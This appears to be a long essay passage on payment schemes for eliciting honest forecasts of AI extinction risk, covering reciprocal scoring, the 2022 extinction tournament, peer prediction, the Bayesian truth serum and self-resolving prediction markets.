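When there is no useful public estimate, w is 1, and k is also 1 for any forecaster who cares about the truth at all, so she reports honestly, as in the original model. If w is 0.5 and a is 0.2, k is 0.17, so she gives her private evidence a third of the weight she should.

Probabilities can't go below zero or above 100%, so this calculation works better in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 1.8% has log-odds of about −4. Suppose the public estimate is 1.8% and a forecaster's private evidence points to 50%. With w at 0.5, her honest belief has log-odds of −2, or 12%. With a at 0.2, her report has log-odds of −3.33, or about 3.4%.

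| Share of motivation from the truth (a) | Weight on private evidence (k) | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 12% |
| 50% | 0.33 | 6.5% |
| 20% | 0.17 | 3.4% |
| 0% | 0 | 1.8% |

These figures assume the prize depends on distance in log-odds. A prize based on percentage points would change them somewhat, but forecasters would still move their reports towards the public estimate.

The same pull affects sceptics. Someone whose private evidence points to 0.1% should believe about 0.4%, but with a = 0.2 would report 1.1%. Honest forecasts of 12% and 0.4% therefore become reports of 3.4% and 1.1%, and an official who saw only the reports would think the forecasters largely agreed. Whether the final estimate is too high or too low depends mostly on the public estimate. If the public estimate is too low, reciprocal scoring keeps the final estimate too low.

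More forecasters don't help. If a thousand people had private evidence that pointed to about 50%, their median report would still be 3.4%. An organiser who knew w and a could work back to the honest beliefs, but w and a are as hard to observe as v, the value of money after a catastrophe.

In the original model, a larger prize leads to more effort and so more accuracy, but here it can make things worse. Doubling the prize lowers a from 0.2 to 0.11, and the report falls from 3.4% to 2.7%. The extra money might lead people to research harder and find better evidence, but they have less reason to look for evidence they will hardly use. The next section covers payment rules meant to draw out private evidence.

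The size of this effect depends on a. Many superforecasters take great pride in being right, and a prize of a few hundred dollars may not matter much to them. In that case the shrinkage would be slight, but offering a prize would also have little benefit.

### A test on questions with known answers

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. After they excluded those who rushed, failed comprehension checks or gave inconsistent answers, 1,284 remained. Each answered ten questions about 30 June, including the price of oil, the number of new COVID cases in India, the temperature in New York and the number of earthquakes worldwide.

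The researchers randomly assigned the participants to three groups. They told the Brier group that $100 prizes would go to the five people whose forecasts came closest to the real outcomes. In the reciprocal group, the prizes were for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The control group heard nothing about accuracy and had a lottery for five $100 prizes. Everyone also received $5 for taking part. Separately, 17 superforecasters answered the same questions.

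The main measure of accuracy was the squared error of each person's central estimate. The second measure used all five estimates, from low to high, that participants gave for each question. The table shows how far errors were above or below the control group's average, in units of that group's standard deviation, so lower numbers mean better accuracy.

| Group | People | Median error, main measure | Median error, second measure | Median time (minutes) |
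|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Reciprocal | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Brier | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

The reciprocal and Brier groups did not differ significantly on the main measure (p = 0.40), but the reciprocal group did worse than the Brier group on the second (p = 0.03). Both groups beat the control group on both measures. These results are encouraging, but each group's standard error was about 0.05, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 0.1 between the reciprocal and Brier groups on the main measure. That is more than half of the reciprocal group's advantage over the control group.

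The reciprocal group did worse on the second measure, but some of the Brier group's advantage may have come from hiding uncertainty. The measure adds up the squared distance of all five estimates from the outcome, so a forecaster does best by moving all five close to the middle, even if she is very unsure. The Brier group gave narrower ranges on some questions. For new cases in India, its typical lowest and highest estimates were 74,000 and 158,000, compared with 65,000 and 197,000 in the reciprocal group.

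The Brier group is also an imperfect benchmark because only the five best forecasters won anything. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* explains that a prize for the top scorer alone encourages people to exaggerate, since a cautious forecast rarely wins. Prizes for the best five out of more than 400 have much the same problem. The reciprocal group therefore matched forecasters who had less incentive to be honest than a proper scoring rule alone would have given them.

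The comparison with the control group is most relevant to deciding whether to ask without payment. It suggests that rewarding accuracy adds a few minutes of work and makes forecasts modestly more accurate. But the researchers also gave the groups different instructions. They asked the control group to answer "naturally and honestly", as if a friend had asked their opinion, and told the other two groups that the study was looking for new superforecasters and that the winners could take part in future competitions. An unpaid group with equally serious instructions might have closed some of the gap.

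### Who was on the other side?

Lehmann sees this experiment as a test of proxy scoring rather than reciprocal scoring. The participants were predicting a panel of superforecasters, whose own prizes depended on the real outcomes, rather than a similar group that was also trying to predict them. Participants could reasonably assume that the panel would be close to the truth, and much closer than they were.

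Karger and colleagues write in their main text that the superforecasters were under Brier scoring, but their appendix shows that participants were told the superforecasters' scores would depend on matching other superforecasters. Participants were also told that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible, so they didn't have to work out for themselves that honesty was the best strategy.

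Lehmann's objection still seems right, and it matters a lot for forecasts of extinction. The superforecasters in the experiment were clearly better at forecasting than the participants, so predicting their answers was almost the same task as predicting reality. The questions also had abundant public data, some of which the survey linked to, so participants had little private evidence to suppress. With extinction from AI, no panel has proved more accurate than everyone else, and people disagree about what counts as evidence.

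An earlier study, in which 167 participants guessed film revenues in Australia, was less favourable. Participants earned more for being close to the median guess. Lehmann reports that they did better than random guessing, but much worse than on questions where their pay depended on real outcomes. Those questions may have been easier, so the comparison doesn't show that the payment rule was at fault.

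The most relevant experiment for extinction is a 2025 study of low-probability events by Atanasov and colleagues. According to Lehmann's review, proxy scoring made forecasts significantly more accurate than asking without payment, and about as accurate as Brier scoring. This is good evidence that proxy scoring can motivate people to think carefully about small probabilities. But the researchers could compare accuracy only because they had something to check the forecasts against, and the proxy may be much less reliable when no such check exists.

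### Forecasting COVID deaths

In August 2020, Karger and colleagues ran a trial closer to the original idea. Two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters predicted how many Americans COVID would kill in 2020 and 2021, and how 13 policies or combinations of policies would change the totals. Over two weeks, the forecasters worked alone for four days and then discussed the questions within their teams. Each person's bonus depended on the squared distance between their forecasts and the other team's medians.

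The two teams ranked the policies very similarly by the number of lives each would save in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Karger and colleagues take this as a sign that the method gives stable answers. It shows that two teams with no contact can reach similar conclusions, which would matter to an official who feared that the result depended on who took part. But the bonus rewarded agreement, and two teams that read the same newspapers and epidemiological models could agree closely and both be wrong.

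They underestimated the death toll. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was nearly 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and the typical forecaster gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths. COVID had killed almost 317,000 people that year by 29 September.

This doesn't show that reciprocal scoring caused the error. Other projections for 2020 were similar as late as September, and the trial had no comparison group with ordinary scoring. Some of the policy rankings also held up reasonably well. The teams expected little from a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, and a later study of 114 areas in Europe found that restrictions on large gatherings were among the least effective measures. Later evidence was weaker for the policy they ranked as the best single one, a three-week stay-at-home order, though real orders were often less strict than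 the one in the question.

In an anonymous survey after the trial, seven of the 19 forecasters who completed it (37%) said they had sometimes not reported their exact beliefs. They estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average. For a forecast of 280,000 deaths, that is a difference of 42,000, roughly as many lives as the teams expected the best combination of policies to save. Much of this difference would cancel out when comparing two forecasts by the same person, but it would remain in the absolute numbers.

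Their reasons were what we would expect from the theory. Seven people had used their own team's median to predict the other team's, even if they thought it was inaccurate. Five thought they could see patterns in how forecasters would respond, four expected the other team to be biased, and three believed they had information the other team lacked. So the safeguards did not fully work, even with carefully chosen forecasters and daily new data on the subject.

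### The 2022 tournament on extinction

The main attempt to use reciprocal scoring on extinction was the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, probably 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, seems to have swapped these two numbers, because her table includes 88 superforecasters on a single question.

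The participants went through four stages, starting with their own forecasts and then discussions in teams, which wrote up the main arguments for and against. They could win money for accurate forecasts of events in the next few years and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. *The Extinction Tournament* points out that most of the money was for things other than predicting extinction.

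Participants in the original procedure gave one number, but tournament participants gave their own forecast and then separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Their reciprocal score depended on those predictions. Hadshar describes the long-range forecasts as incentivised, but as she explains the rule, a participant's own estimate of extinction by 2100 had no effect on their reciprocal score. Someone who believed 20% could report 20% and correctly predict that the superforecasters would say 0.4%, without lowering their score.

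This encourages honesty more than asking for a single number would have, because it removes forecasters' reason to move their answers towards the public view. But it makes the tournament's famous estimates much closer to unpaid answers, although the forecasters had other good reasons to think hard about the subject.

| Group | Extinction from AI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
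| AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the top fifth for predicting others (16) | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
| AI experts in the top fifth for predicting others (5) | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

All of the figures are medians. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 6%.

The estimates for 2030 need extra caution because reciprocal scoring applied only to later years. If the organisers scored the 2030 question on its outcome, forecasters again had a small incentive to say zero. The participants also stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so even the estimates for 2100 are weak evidence of what the same people would think today.

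The sample of experts was skewed. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, which could have raised the 3%.

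Very few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they had little fear of soon being embarrassed by events. The format may also have made people less likely to change their minds. One participant found the work slow and tiring, often waited more than a week for feedback, and felt no connection with a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Anonymity was meant to guard against collusion, but it may also reduce effort.

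In the tournament, people with good forecasting records and specialists read each other's arguments for months and did not converge. Whatever the cause, this is a problem for the theory behind reciprocal scoring, because Anna's hard work helps only if the others expect to reach her answer by working equally hard.

### Do people who predict others well know more about extinction?

Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk. The superforecasters in the top fifth put the risk from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people, put it at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts.

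One explanation is skill. *Reciprocal Scoring* assumes that a good forecaster can predict what other good forecasters will conclude, and *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* provides some evidence that this ability indicates skill. It reports that scoring people on how well they predict a crowd's forecasts identifies good forecasters almost as well as scoring them on outcomes. If the same were true of forecasts for 2100, an official should give more weight to the low estimates.

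But this evidence comes from questions that resolve quickly, and the tournament gives little support for extending it to long-term questions. After the tournament's first 38 questions resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risk (discussed further in the section on early indicators).

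Familiarity with each other's views, rather than knowledge about AI, explains at least part of the superforecasters' advantage. Hadshar reports that they were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say. Their higher scores came from predicting other superforecasters, who belong to a fairly small community and have spent years discussing forecasts with each other.

People also tend to assume that others share their views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that participants who were very worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of the risk. This error is a mild reason to doubt their judgement in general, but it doesn't show that they misjudged AI. An engineer can be right that a dam is cracked even if she wrongly expects other engineers to agree.

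The scoring formula could have added to the effect. Suppose the experts' median is 3%. A participant who believes 0.01% guesses that they will say 0.3%, and one who believes 30% guesses 10%. The sceptic's guess is too low by a factor of 10, and the worried participant's is too high by a factor of about three. But they miss by 2.7 and 7 percentage points, so a rule based on squared gaps would penalise the worried participant almost seven times as heavily. If the tournament measured distance in this way, a low guess could never lose much, which gave people with low estimates an advantage.

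The pattern held for nuclear weapons and pandemics as well as AI. But people who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others, so the results may all reflect a single difference between generally worried and generally unworried people, rather than independently confirm the pattern.

A future tournament could separate these explanations by scoring people only on how well they predict a group they don't belong to, and measuring the gaps in log-odds. If the best predictors still gave low estimates, familiarity and the scoring formula would be much less plausible explanations. The paired answers also help judge individuals. A participant whose own estimate is 10%, and who correctly predicts that superforecasters will say 0.4% and AI experts 3%, evidently knows how unusual her view is. She may still be wrong, but her high estimate doesn't come from assuming that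 everyone agrees with her.

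## Paying for reports without an outcome: peer prediction, truth serums and self-resolving markets

When an organiser pays forecasters to match other people's forecasts, those with unusual evidence often earn more by withholding it. For about twenty years, economists and computer scientists have looked for payment rules that compare people's reports but still reward revealing unusual evidence. Like reciprocal scoring, these rules let the organiser pay straight away, but each depends on an assumption about how forecasters' beliefs are related, and these assumptions are hard to defend for AI risk.

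### Why paying for agreement hides evidence

The simplest rule, output agreement, pays two people when their answers match, as in the picture-labelling game from 2004. If every AI researcher has seen a published median of 5%, and one has also seen an alarming internal test that raises her own estimate to 20%, she is still more likely to be paid if she says 5%.

Yet such games have been very successful in practice. Waggoner and Chen, in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, set out to explain this success, which the games achieve without the assumptions that more sophisticated schemes need. Labelling a picture of a cat only requires learning what everybody already knows. For extinction from AI, the published surveys already contain roughly that common knowledge, and an official can read them for free.

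### Peer prediction

In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a better rule, which pays a person according to how well her report predicts a colleague's. The two reports need not match. This can work because her private evidence changes what she expects others to have seen.

Suppose experts all start with a 20% belief that AI will cause extinction, and each then sees one piece of private evidence, either alarming or reassuring. Each expert has an 80% chance of seeing alarming evidence if extinction is coming, and a 20% chance if it isn't. An expert who sees alarming evidence should raise her belief in extinction to 50% and put the chance that a given colleague has also seen alarming evidence at 50%. For an expert who sees reassuring evidence, those figures should be about 6% and 24%.

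The organiser asks each expert only which kind of evidence she saw. He treats "alarming" as a 50% forecast that a randomly chosen colleague will say "alarming", and "reassuring" as a 24% forecast of the same thing. He then pays $100 × (1 − Brier score):

| Her report | Colleague says "alarming" | Colleague says "reassuring" |
|---|---|---|
| "Alarming" | $75.00 | $75.00 |
| "Reassuring" | $41.52 | $94.46 |

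An expert whose colleague is honest expects $75 for telling the truth and $68 for lying if her evidence is alarming, and $82 for telling the truth and $75 for lying if it is reassuring. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying as long as everyone else tells the truth.

Unfortunately, there are other equilibria. If all the experts say "reassuring" whatever they have seen, each of them earns $94.46, compared with an average of about $80 when everyone is honest. Nobody gains by switching to "alarming", which would earn only $75. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium, because the reports no longer depend on the evidence. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) note in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that honesty is typically not the best-paid equilibrium under peer prediction. Here the best-paid equilibrium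 also hides the danger. That will be common in surveys about extinction, because "reassuring" is the easier answer to agree on when alarming evidence is rarer.

The organiser also needs to know the 20%, 80% and 20% in advance, and the experts have to accept those numbers. With the payments above, an expert who thinks a colleague is less than 37% likely to say "alarming" expects to earn more by saying "reassuring", even if her own evidence is alarming. The employee with the secret test result could easily be in that position. If the organiser knew how often experts would see alarming evidence when AI was going to kill everyone, he would already know much of what he wanted to learn from the survey.

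Peer prediction also fails if a person's evidence doesn't help her predict the report that determines her pay. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper about AI agents that do economic theory, includes an example. One of its methods produced a plan to elicit honest grades through peer prediction, but the plan scored each grader against a figure that was independent of what that grader had seen. The method's internal reviewer rejected the plan because a grader could do at least as well by always giving the same grade.

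Newer rules make honesty the best-paid equilibrium, but they generally need several similar questions. One family that Lehmann reviews needs more than twice as many questions as there are possible answers, so asking forecasters to choose between five probability ranges would require at least 11 questions. There is only one question about extinction from AI. An organiser could add questions on pandemics and nuclear war, but there is little reason to expect answers to be related in the same way from one of these questions to the next, as the rules require.

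### Players who learned to agree

Miller and his co-authors thought people would probably settle on honesty anyway, because they often can't communicate with each other and many prefer not to lie. Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this in *Trick or Treat* (2014) on more than 3,000 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

Players in groups of three or four imagined they were children visiting a house on Halloween. The house was one of two types, which gave out chocolates and gummy bears in different proportions. In each of 20 or 30 rounds, each player secretly received one sweet and then told a clown which kind it was. Players couldn't talk to each other, but they could see a summary of what the others had claimed in earlier rounds. In one version of the game, the clown paid honest players an average of $0.91 a round, while players who all named the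 same sweet earned $1.20 or $1.50 each, depending on the sweet.

Most players learned to lie together when that paid better than honesty. Gao and colleagues also tried payments under which players who all made the same claim earned only $0.15, compared with $0.50 for honest players. This stopped the unanimous claims but didn't make players honest. In the control group, whose pay didn't depend on their claims, most players told the truth consistently.

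Lehmann points out that two features of the experiment favour asking without payment. Players had many rounds to learn how to game the rule, and telling the truth took no effort. A survey on extinction would usually happen once, and an honest answer might take weeks of work, so not paying could do more harm. On the other hand, AI researchers wouldn't need 20 rounds to settle on a shared answer, since they could all report a well-known survey median.

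### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Peer prediction requires the organiser to know what experts believed before they saw their evidence. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, removed this requirement by asking people a second question. Each person gives her own answer and predicts what share of the others will give each possible answer. An answer then earns

ln(share of people who gave it / average share that people predicted for it),

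where the average is a geometric mean. The score is positive for an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted, and negative for one that turns out to be rarer. The organiser also rewards accurate predictions, using a logarithmic scoring rule.

Suppose an organiser asks 100 experts whether the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is above 5%. Thirty say yes, and they predict on average that 40% will say yes. The other 70 say no and predict on average that 15% will say yes. The geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" is about 20%. Since 30% actually said yes, "yes" scores ln(30/20), or about 0.40. "No" scores about −0.09, because 70% said no and the geometric mean of the predictions for "no" is about 77%. The minority answer scores higher, which could not happen under a rule that rewarded agreement.

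Before the results come in, a worried expert expects 40% of experts to say yes. She knows that unworried experts expect fewer, so she expects the average prediction to be below 40% and "yes" to be surprisingly common. If her predictions are right, "yes" will earn 0.59 and "no" will earn −0.21. An unworried expert reasons the same way about his own answer, and expects "no" to earn 0.05 and "yes" to earn −0.15. They can't both be right about the results, but each expects to earn more by answering honestly.

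The argument depends on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) cites many experiments in which people did so. In the first, students willing to walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent" expected more of the other students to agree to it than students who refused did. The worried participants in the 2022 tournament also fit this pattern, because they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

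### Camps, ranges and small panels

Not everybody reasons like this. A worried engineer may believe that only 5% of experts will say "yes", although people predict 10% on average. By her own estimate, "yes" will earn −0.69 and "no" about 0.05, so she expects to score better by lying. A sceptic who thinks his field has succumbed to a fashion for doom may expect 60% to say "yes" when others predict 40%. He also expects to score better by lying, in his case by saying "yes". The theory excludes both of them by assuming a common prior. Under that assumption, people who give the same answer should also make the same prediction. Lehmann notes that an organiser could easily check this, but that no study has reported doing so, and that public data from similar surveys show respondents starting from very different beliefs.

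Even with a common prior, the reward for honesty can almost vanish. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, a 2026 paper on using Prelec's score to train language models, cites two such cases from his original paper. In the first, people already know roughly how others will answer. If a recent survey has convinced everyone that about 20% of experts will say yes, a worried expert might predict 21% and an unworried one 19.75%. The worried expert's expected gain from honesty then falls from 0.80 to about 0.06. A well-publicised survey of AI researchers therefore weakens the truth serum's incentive for honesty in the next survey.

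In the second case, people give the same answer for different reasons. One expert may say yes because she expects AI systems to escape human control, and another because he expects terrorists to use them to make a pathogen. Each expert can then infer less from their own reason about how many others will say yes.

The truth serum also works only with categories. The score depends on how many people gave the same answer, and hardly anyone will say exactly 3.7%. An organiser would have to offer ranges, such as below 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 20%, and above 20%. An official could not then tell 6% from 19%, and the score doesn't depend on the order of the ranges. Lehmann found an odd result of this in a study that used the truth serum for long-term energy prices. Experts would have scored well if they predicted that the price of oil in Australia would rise by 11% to 25% or by more than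 50%, but would have had a negative score if they predicted something in between.

The serum also needs a lot of people. With 20 respondents, each one accounts for 5% of the answers. Suppose people predict on average that 2% will choose the highest range, and only one person does. Its share is then 5%, so she earns ln(5/2), or 0.92, if the organiser includes her own answer in the count. A small panel would therefore reward eccentric answers. Later versions work with two or three people but are even harder to explain.

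In 2017, Prelec and others proposed combining opinions by treating the surprisingly common answer as correct, which in the example would mean siding with the 30 experts who put the risk above 5%. The method beat majority voting in their own tests, but other researchers found little or no improvement. For extinction, "yes" could be surprisingly common merely because sceptics knew few worried people and underestimated how many there were.

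### Telling people that honesty pays

Weaver and Prelec's main tests asked people which names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were fake, so anyone who claimed to recognise one of those was being dishonest or careless. In the first experiment, 133 people saw 72 items. The researchers told one group that a scoring method "recently invented by an MIT professor" rewarded honesty, and that the top-scoring third would each get $25. In the control group, a random third got $25. Some people in each group also earned ten cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

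The truth-serum group claimed to recognise about as many real items as the control group but fewer fakes, even with the ten-cent temptation. They also took longer, averaging 7 minutes 23 seconds compared with 6 minutes 28 seconds. In another experiment, people asked hypothetically said they would donate 77% of their earnings, but those who had to pay gave 44%. With the truth serum, the hypothetical answer fell to 47%.

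These effects are large, but their cause is unclear. The researchers had told participants that honesty would earn them more, and most participants couldn't check this. Lehmann calls this "the intimidation method" and finds that most tests of truth serums tested only the statement that honesty pays. In a study of coin flips and dice rolls by Frank and others (2017), the statement reduced cheating, and showing people their actual scores added very little. The statement doesn't always work so well. When Barrage and Lee (2010) asked students to vote on a donation, 40% voted for it when the vote was real and 81% when it was hypothetical. With the statement, the hypothetical figure was still 66%, and warning students that people tend to exaggerate their generosity worked equally well.

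The best evidence for the formula itself comes from an experiment in which Weaver and Prelec showed participants their scores without any explanation. Participants claimed to recognise fewer fake names as the survey went on, which suggests that people can learn from the scores, but only over a series of questions. Saying whether you recognise a name also requires no research, unlike estimating the chance of extinction.

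Even if the statement alone makes people more honest, a government that used it in a survey on extinction might be telling respondents something false. Honesty maximises a person's expected score only if everyone else is honest and the theory's other assumptions hold, and the lonely engineer above would earn more by lying. In a well-known survey of psychologists, researchers assured respondents that the truth serum rewarded truthful answers about their own research misconduct, then asked them how many of the guilty would not admit it. If the researchers expected some people to lie, they had no basis for the assurance.

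Organisers of ordinary forecasting tournaments also tell people to be honest without going through the mathematics, but under a proper scoring rule that advice is correct for anyone who cares only about the expected payment. Lehmann worries that respondents to truth serums will learn to distrust the claim that honesty pays best, and says the ethics of making it have received too little attention. The danger seems greatest with AI researchers, many of whom could read Prelec's paper in an afternoon and find the conditions that the organiser left out. An official who had misled them would lose their cooperation and give critics an easy reason to dismiss the result.

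An organiser using the truth serum could make a weaker, true claim, such as "if other people answer honestly and have a similar background to yours, honest answers should earn the most on average", and publish the formula. Asking people to sign an oath to tell the truth is simpler and involves no deception. An oath was less effective than the truth serum in Weaver and Prelec's comparison, but the serum had the benefit of the stronger claim.

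### Simpler rules, and a failed test on long-term forecasting

Some newer schemes are easier to explain, such as peer betting, in which a person bets on what other people will report. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) tested it by asking people which of two boxes of marbles the experimenters had secretly chosen. Participants could do extra unpaid tasks to see marbles drawn from the chosen box, and doing more of these tasks led to better predictions. The researchers explained the payments in full and gave no hint that honesty was the best strategy. Lehmann reports that people with peer bets did more of the extra tasks than people with no reward for accuracy, but fewer than people who bet on the real answer.

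This is more relevant to extinction than the tests on fake names, because it shows that people will gather evidence even when their pay depends only on what others say. But the marbles gave everyone the same kind of evidence about the same box, and nobody disputed what a blue marble meant. A closely related scheme had no effect on honesty in another 2025 study.

Choice-matching pairs an unverifiable question with one that people can check. Forecasters might say whether they put the risk of extinction above 5%, and also forecast whether AI will cause some specified accident by the end of 2027. Each person's pay depends partly on her own accuracy about the accident and partly on the average accuracy of everyone who gave the same answer about extinction. A worried forecaster should therefore expect to earn more by answering the extinction question honestly if she thinks other worried people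 will forecast the accident better than sceptics, and by claiming to be a sceptic if she thinks they will do worse. The 2022 tournament found no correlation between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risk, so a forecaster who knew this would have little financial reason to choose either answer about extinction.

*The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, a 2020 study by Mandal and others, compared several payment rules, including one that combined peer prediction with ordinary scoring. Lehmann found that it provides almost no evidence about long-term forecasts. In every group, participants' average error was larger than random guessing would produce, so there was no knowledge for a payment rule to bring out. The researchers also compared participants' reports with averages from an earlier tournament, whose forecasters had been paid for accuracy, instead of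 with each other. This removed the main weakness of peer prediction from the test. The combined rule kept people more engaged, but this doesn't justify the researchers' conclusion that it would be best for long-term questions.

### A market that ends at random

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, proposed the scheme that comes closest to what an official wants, because it produces a single probability and needs no outcome. It works as follows:

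1. The market starts with a public estimate, say 5%.
2. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and gives her own.
3. After each forecast, the market ends with a small fixed probability. If this is 1 in 60, an average of 60 people take part.
4. When it ends, the last forecast takes the place of the outcome.
5. The last few forecasters, say ten, get a flat fee. Everyone before them earns money for moving the market towards the last forecast and loses money for moving it away.

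If r is the last forecast, q is hers and q′ is the one just before hers, she earns

r × ln(q / q′) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q′)).

Suppose the organiser multiplies this by $1,000. A forecaster who moves the market from 5% to 10% gains about $36 if the last forecast is 12% and loses about $24 if it is 4%.

The random ending stops the last forecaster from exploiting her position. Her forecast determines what everyone else earns, but *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) explains that she can't know she is last until it is too late to take advantage of it.

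The flat fee addresses a forecaster's incentive to lie when few others will follow her. Srinivasan and colleagues give the example of a question that starts at 50%. The first forecaster will see evidence that should move her to either 49% or 99%, and in this case it points to 49%. The second forecaster knows almost nothing and will stay close to whatever the first one says. If payment depends only on how well the two forecasts match, an honest report of 49% scores −0.693. If she says 99% instead, the second forecaster believes her and she scores −0.055, because two confident forecasts that agree score better than two uncertain ones. She would have much less reason to lie if many people with their own evidence came after her, since they would move the market back. The scheme therefore uses the last forecast to score only those who are far enough from the end, and pays the rest the flat fee.

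Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if enough forecasters report between a person's turn and the end of the market. Uninformative equilibria still exist, but forecasters have much less reason to choose them than under peer prediction. If everyone repeats the same number, only the first forecaster can move the market, so only the first can earn more than the flat fee.

It would be a mistake for an organiser to track the risk of extinction continuously by keeping the market open and scoring each person against whoever came, say, ten places later. Forecasters could alternate between 0% and 100%, so that each one reversed the previous forecast and matched the one ten places later. The organiser would then owe them an infinite amount under the formula.

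### Does AI risk fit the assumptions?

The proof assumes that forecasters reason perfectly about probabilities and care only about their average payment. It also assumes that they have a common prior, that each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's once we know whether extinction will happen, and that others can work out a person's evidence from her forecast. Each person's evidence must also be useful but not decisive.

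The common prior is the most doubtful of these. Suppose 80% of potential forecasters are sceptics who believe 0.4%, the rest are worried people who believe 20%, and neither group learns anything from the other. As with proxy scoring, a forecaster does best by reporting the average value she expects for the last forecast. If she expects the last forecaster to be honest, that is 0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 20%, or about 4.3%. Forecasters in both groups therefore report 4.3%, which none of them believes. If the organiser had invited equal numbers from the two groups, they would all report 10.2%. If she instead expects the last forecaster to reason as she does, nothing keeps the reports at 4.3%.

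Independent evidence is nearly as hard to find, because people who worry about AI have mostly read the same arguments, and so have the people who don't. Suppose the market starts at 5%, and ten forecasters have all read one essay that ought to double the odds of extinction. If they count the essay only once between them, the market rises to about 9.5%. If each mistakes the earlier forecasts for fresh evidence and doubles the odds again, it rises to 98%. Sensible people would notice the mistake before then, but a number alone doesn't show them what it was based on. Publishing reasons alongside the forecasts would help.

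Srinivasan and colleagues point out that the theory of ordinary prediction markets relies on the same independence condition, but violating it has worse consequences in a self-resolving market. People who count one essay as ten separate pieces of evidence lose money in an ordinary market when the outcome is known, whereas in a self-resolving market the last forecaster may have made the same error, and then they all get paid.

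Their results also show how many forecasters must come after a person for her to expect the last forecast to match her own belief. If experts are 80% likely to see alarming evidence when extinction is coming and 20% likely otherwise, 21 later forecasters with independent evidence guarantee a gap of at most one percentage point. With weaker evidence, at 60% and 40%, it takes 149. A gap of one point is large for extinction, and reducing it to a tenth of a point with the weaker evidence takes 262. These numbers are conservative, so fewer people might be enough in practice. But if the scheme required 149 later forecasters and the market averaged 199 people, any given forecaster would have a 53% chance of getting only the flat fee, which is not very different from being asked without pay.

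*Carroll Mechanisms* identifies a related difficulty with markets that anyone can join. The organiser can't easily ensure that the last forecaster knows enough that the others don't. For example, the last 149 accounts might belong to a few dozen people, or their owners might all have read the same three papers.

If too few people with separate evidence follow, the payments favour exaggeration, particularly upwards. In a market that stands at 10%, a forecaster who persuades everyone after her to say 1% earns $71 on the $1,000 scale, but she earns $511 if she persuades them to say 50%, because a 10% forecast has more room to rise than to fall. Later forecasters can't check whether an AI company employee who hints at terrifying secret results is telling the truth.

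A campaigner's distortion of the forecast is also harder to correct than in an ordinary market. If a lobbyist pushes the forecast down to 0.1%, others profit from moving it back up only if they expect the last forecaster to ignore the lobbyist too.

### Tests with urns and language models

Srinivasan and colleagues say the most important next step is to test their scheme. The experiments that Lehmann reviews used simpler markets, which pay everyone according to the market's own price, either at the close or averaged over time. In one experiment (Ahlstrom-Vij 2020), people traded play money on the share of black balls in an urn after seeing a few balls drawn. A market that ended at random and paid according to its own closing price was as accurate as one that paid according to the contents of the urn. But very few participants passed a test on the rules, so many may have thought they were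 in an ordinary market. Slamka and others (2012) found that three kinds of self-resolving market did slightly worse than an ordinary one. Their study had only 78 participants, whose forecasts on yes-or-no questions were no better than chance.

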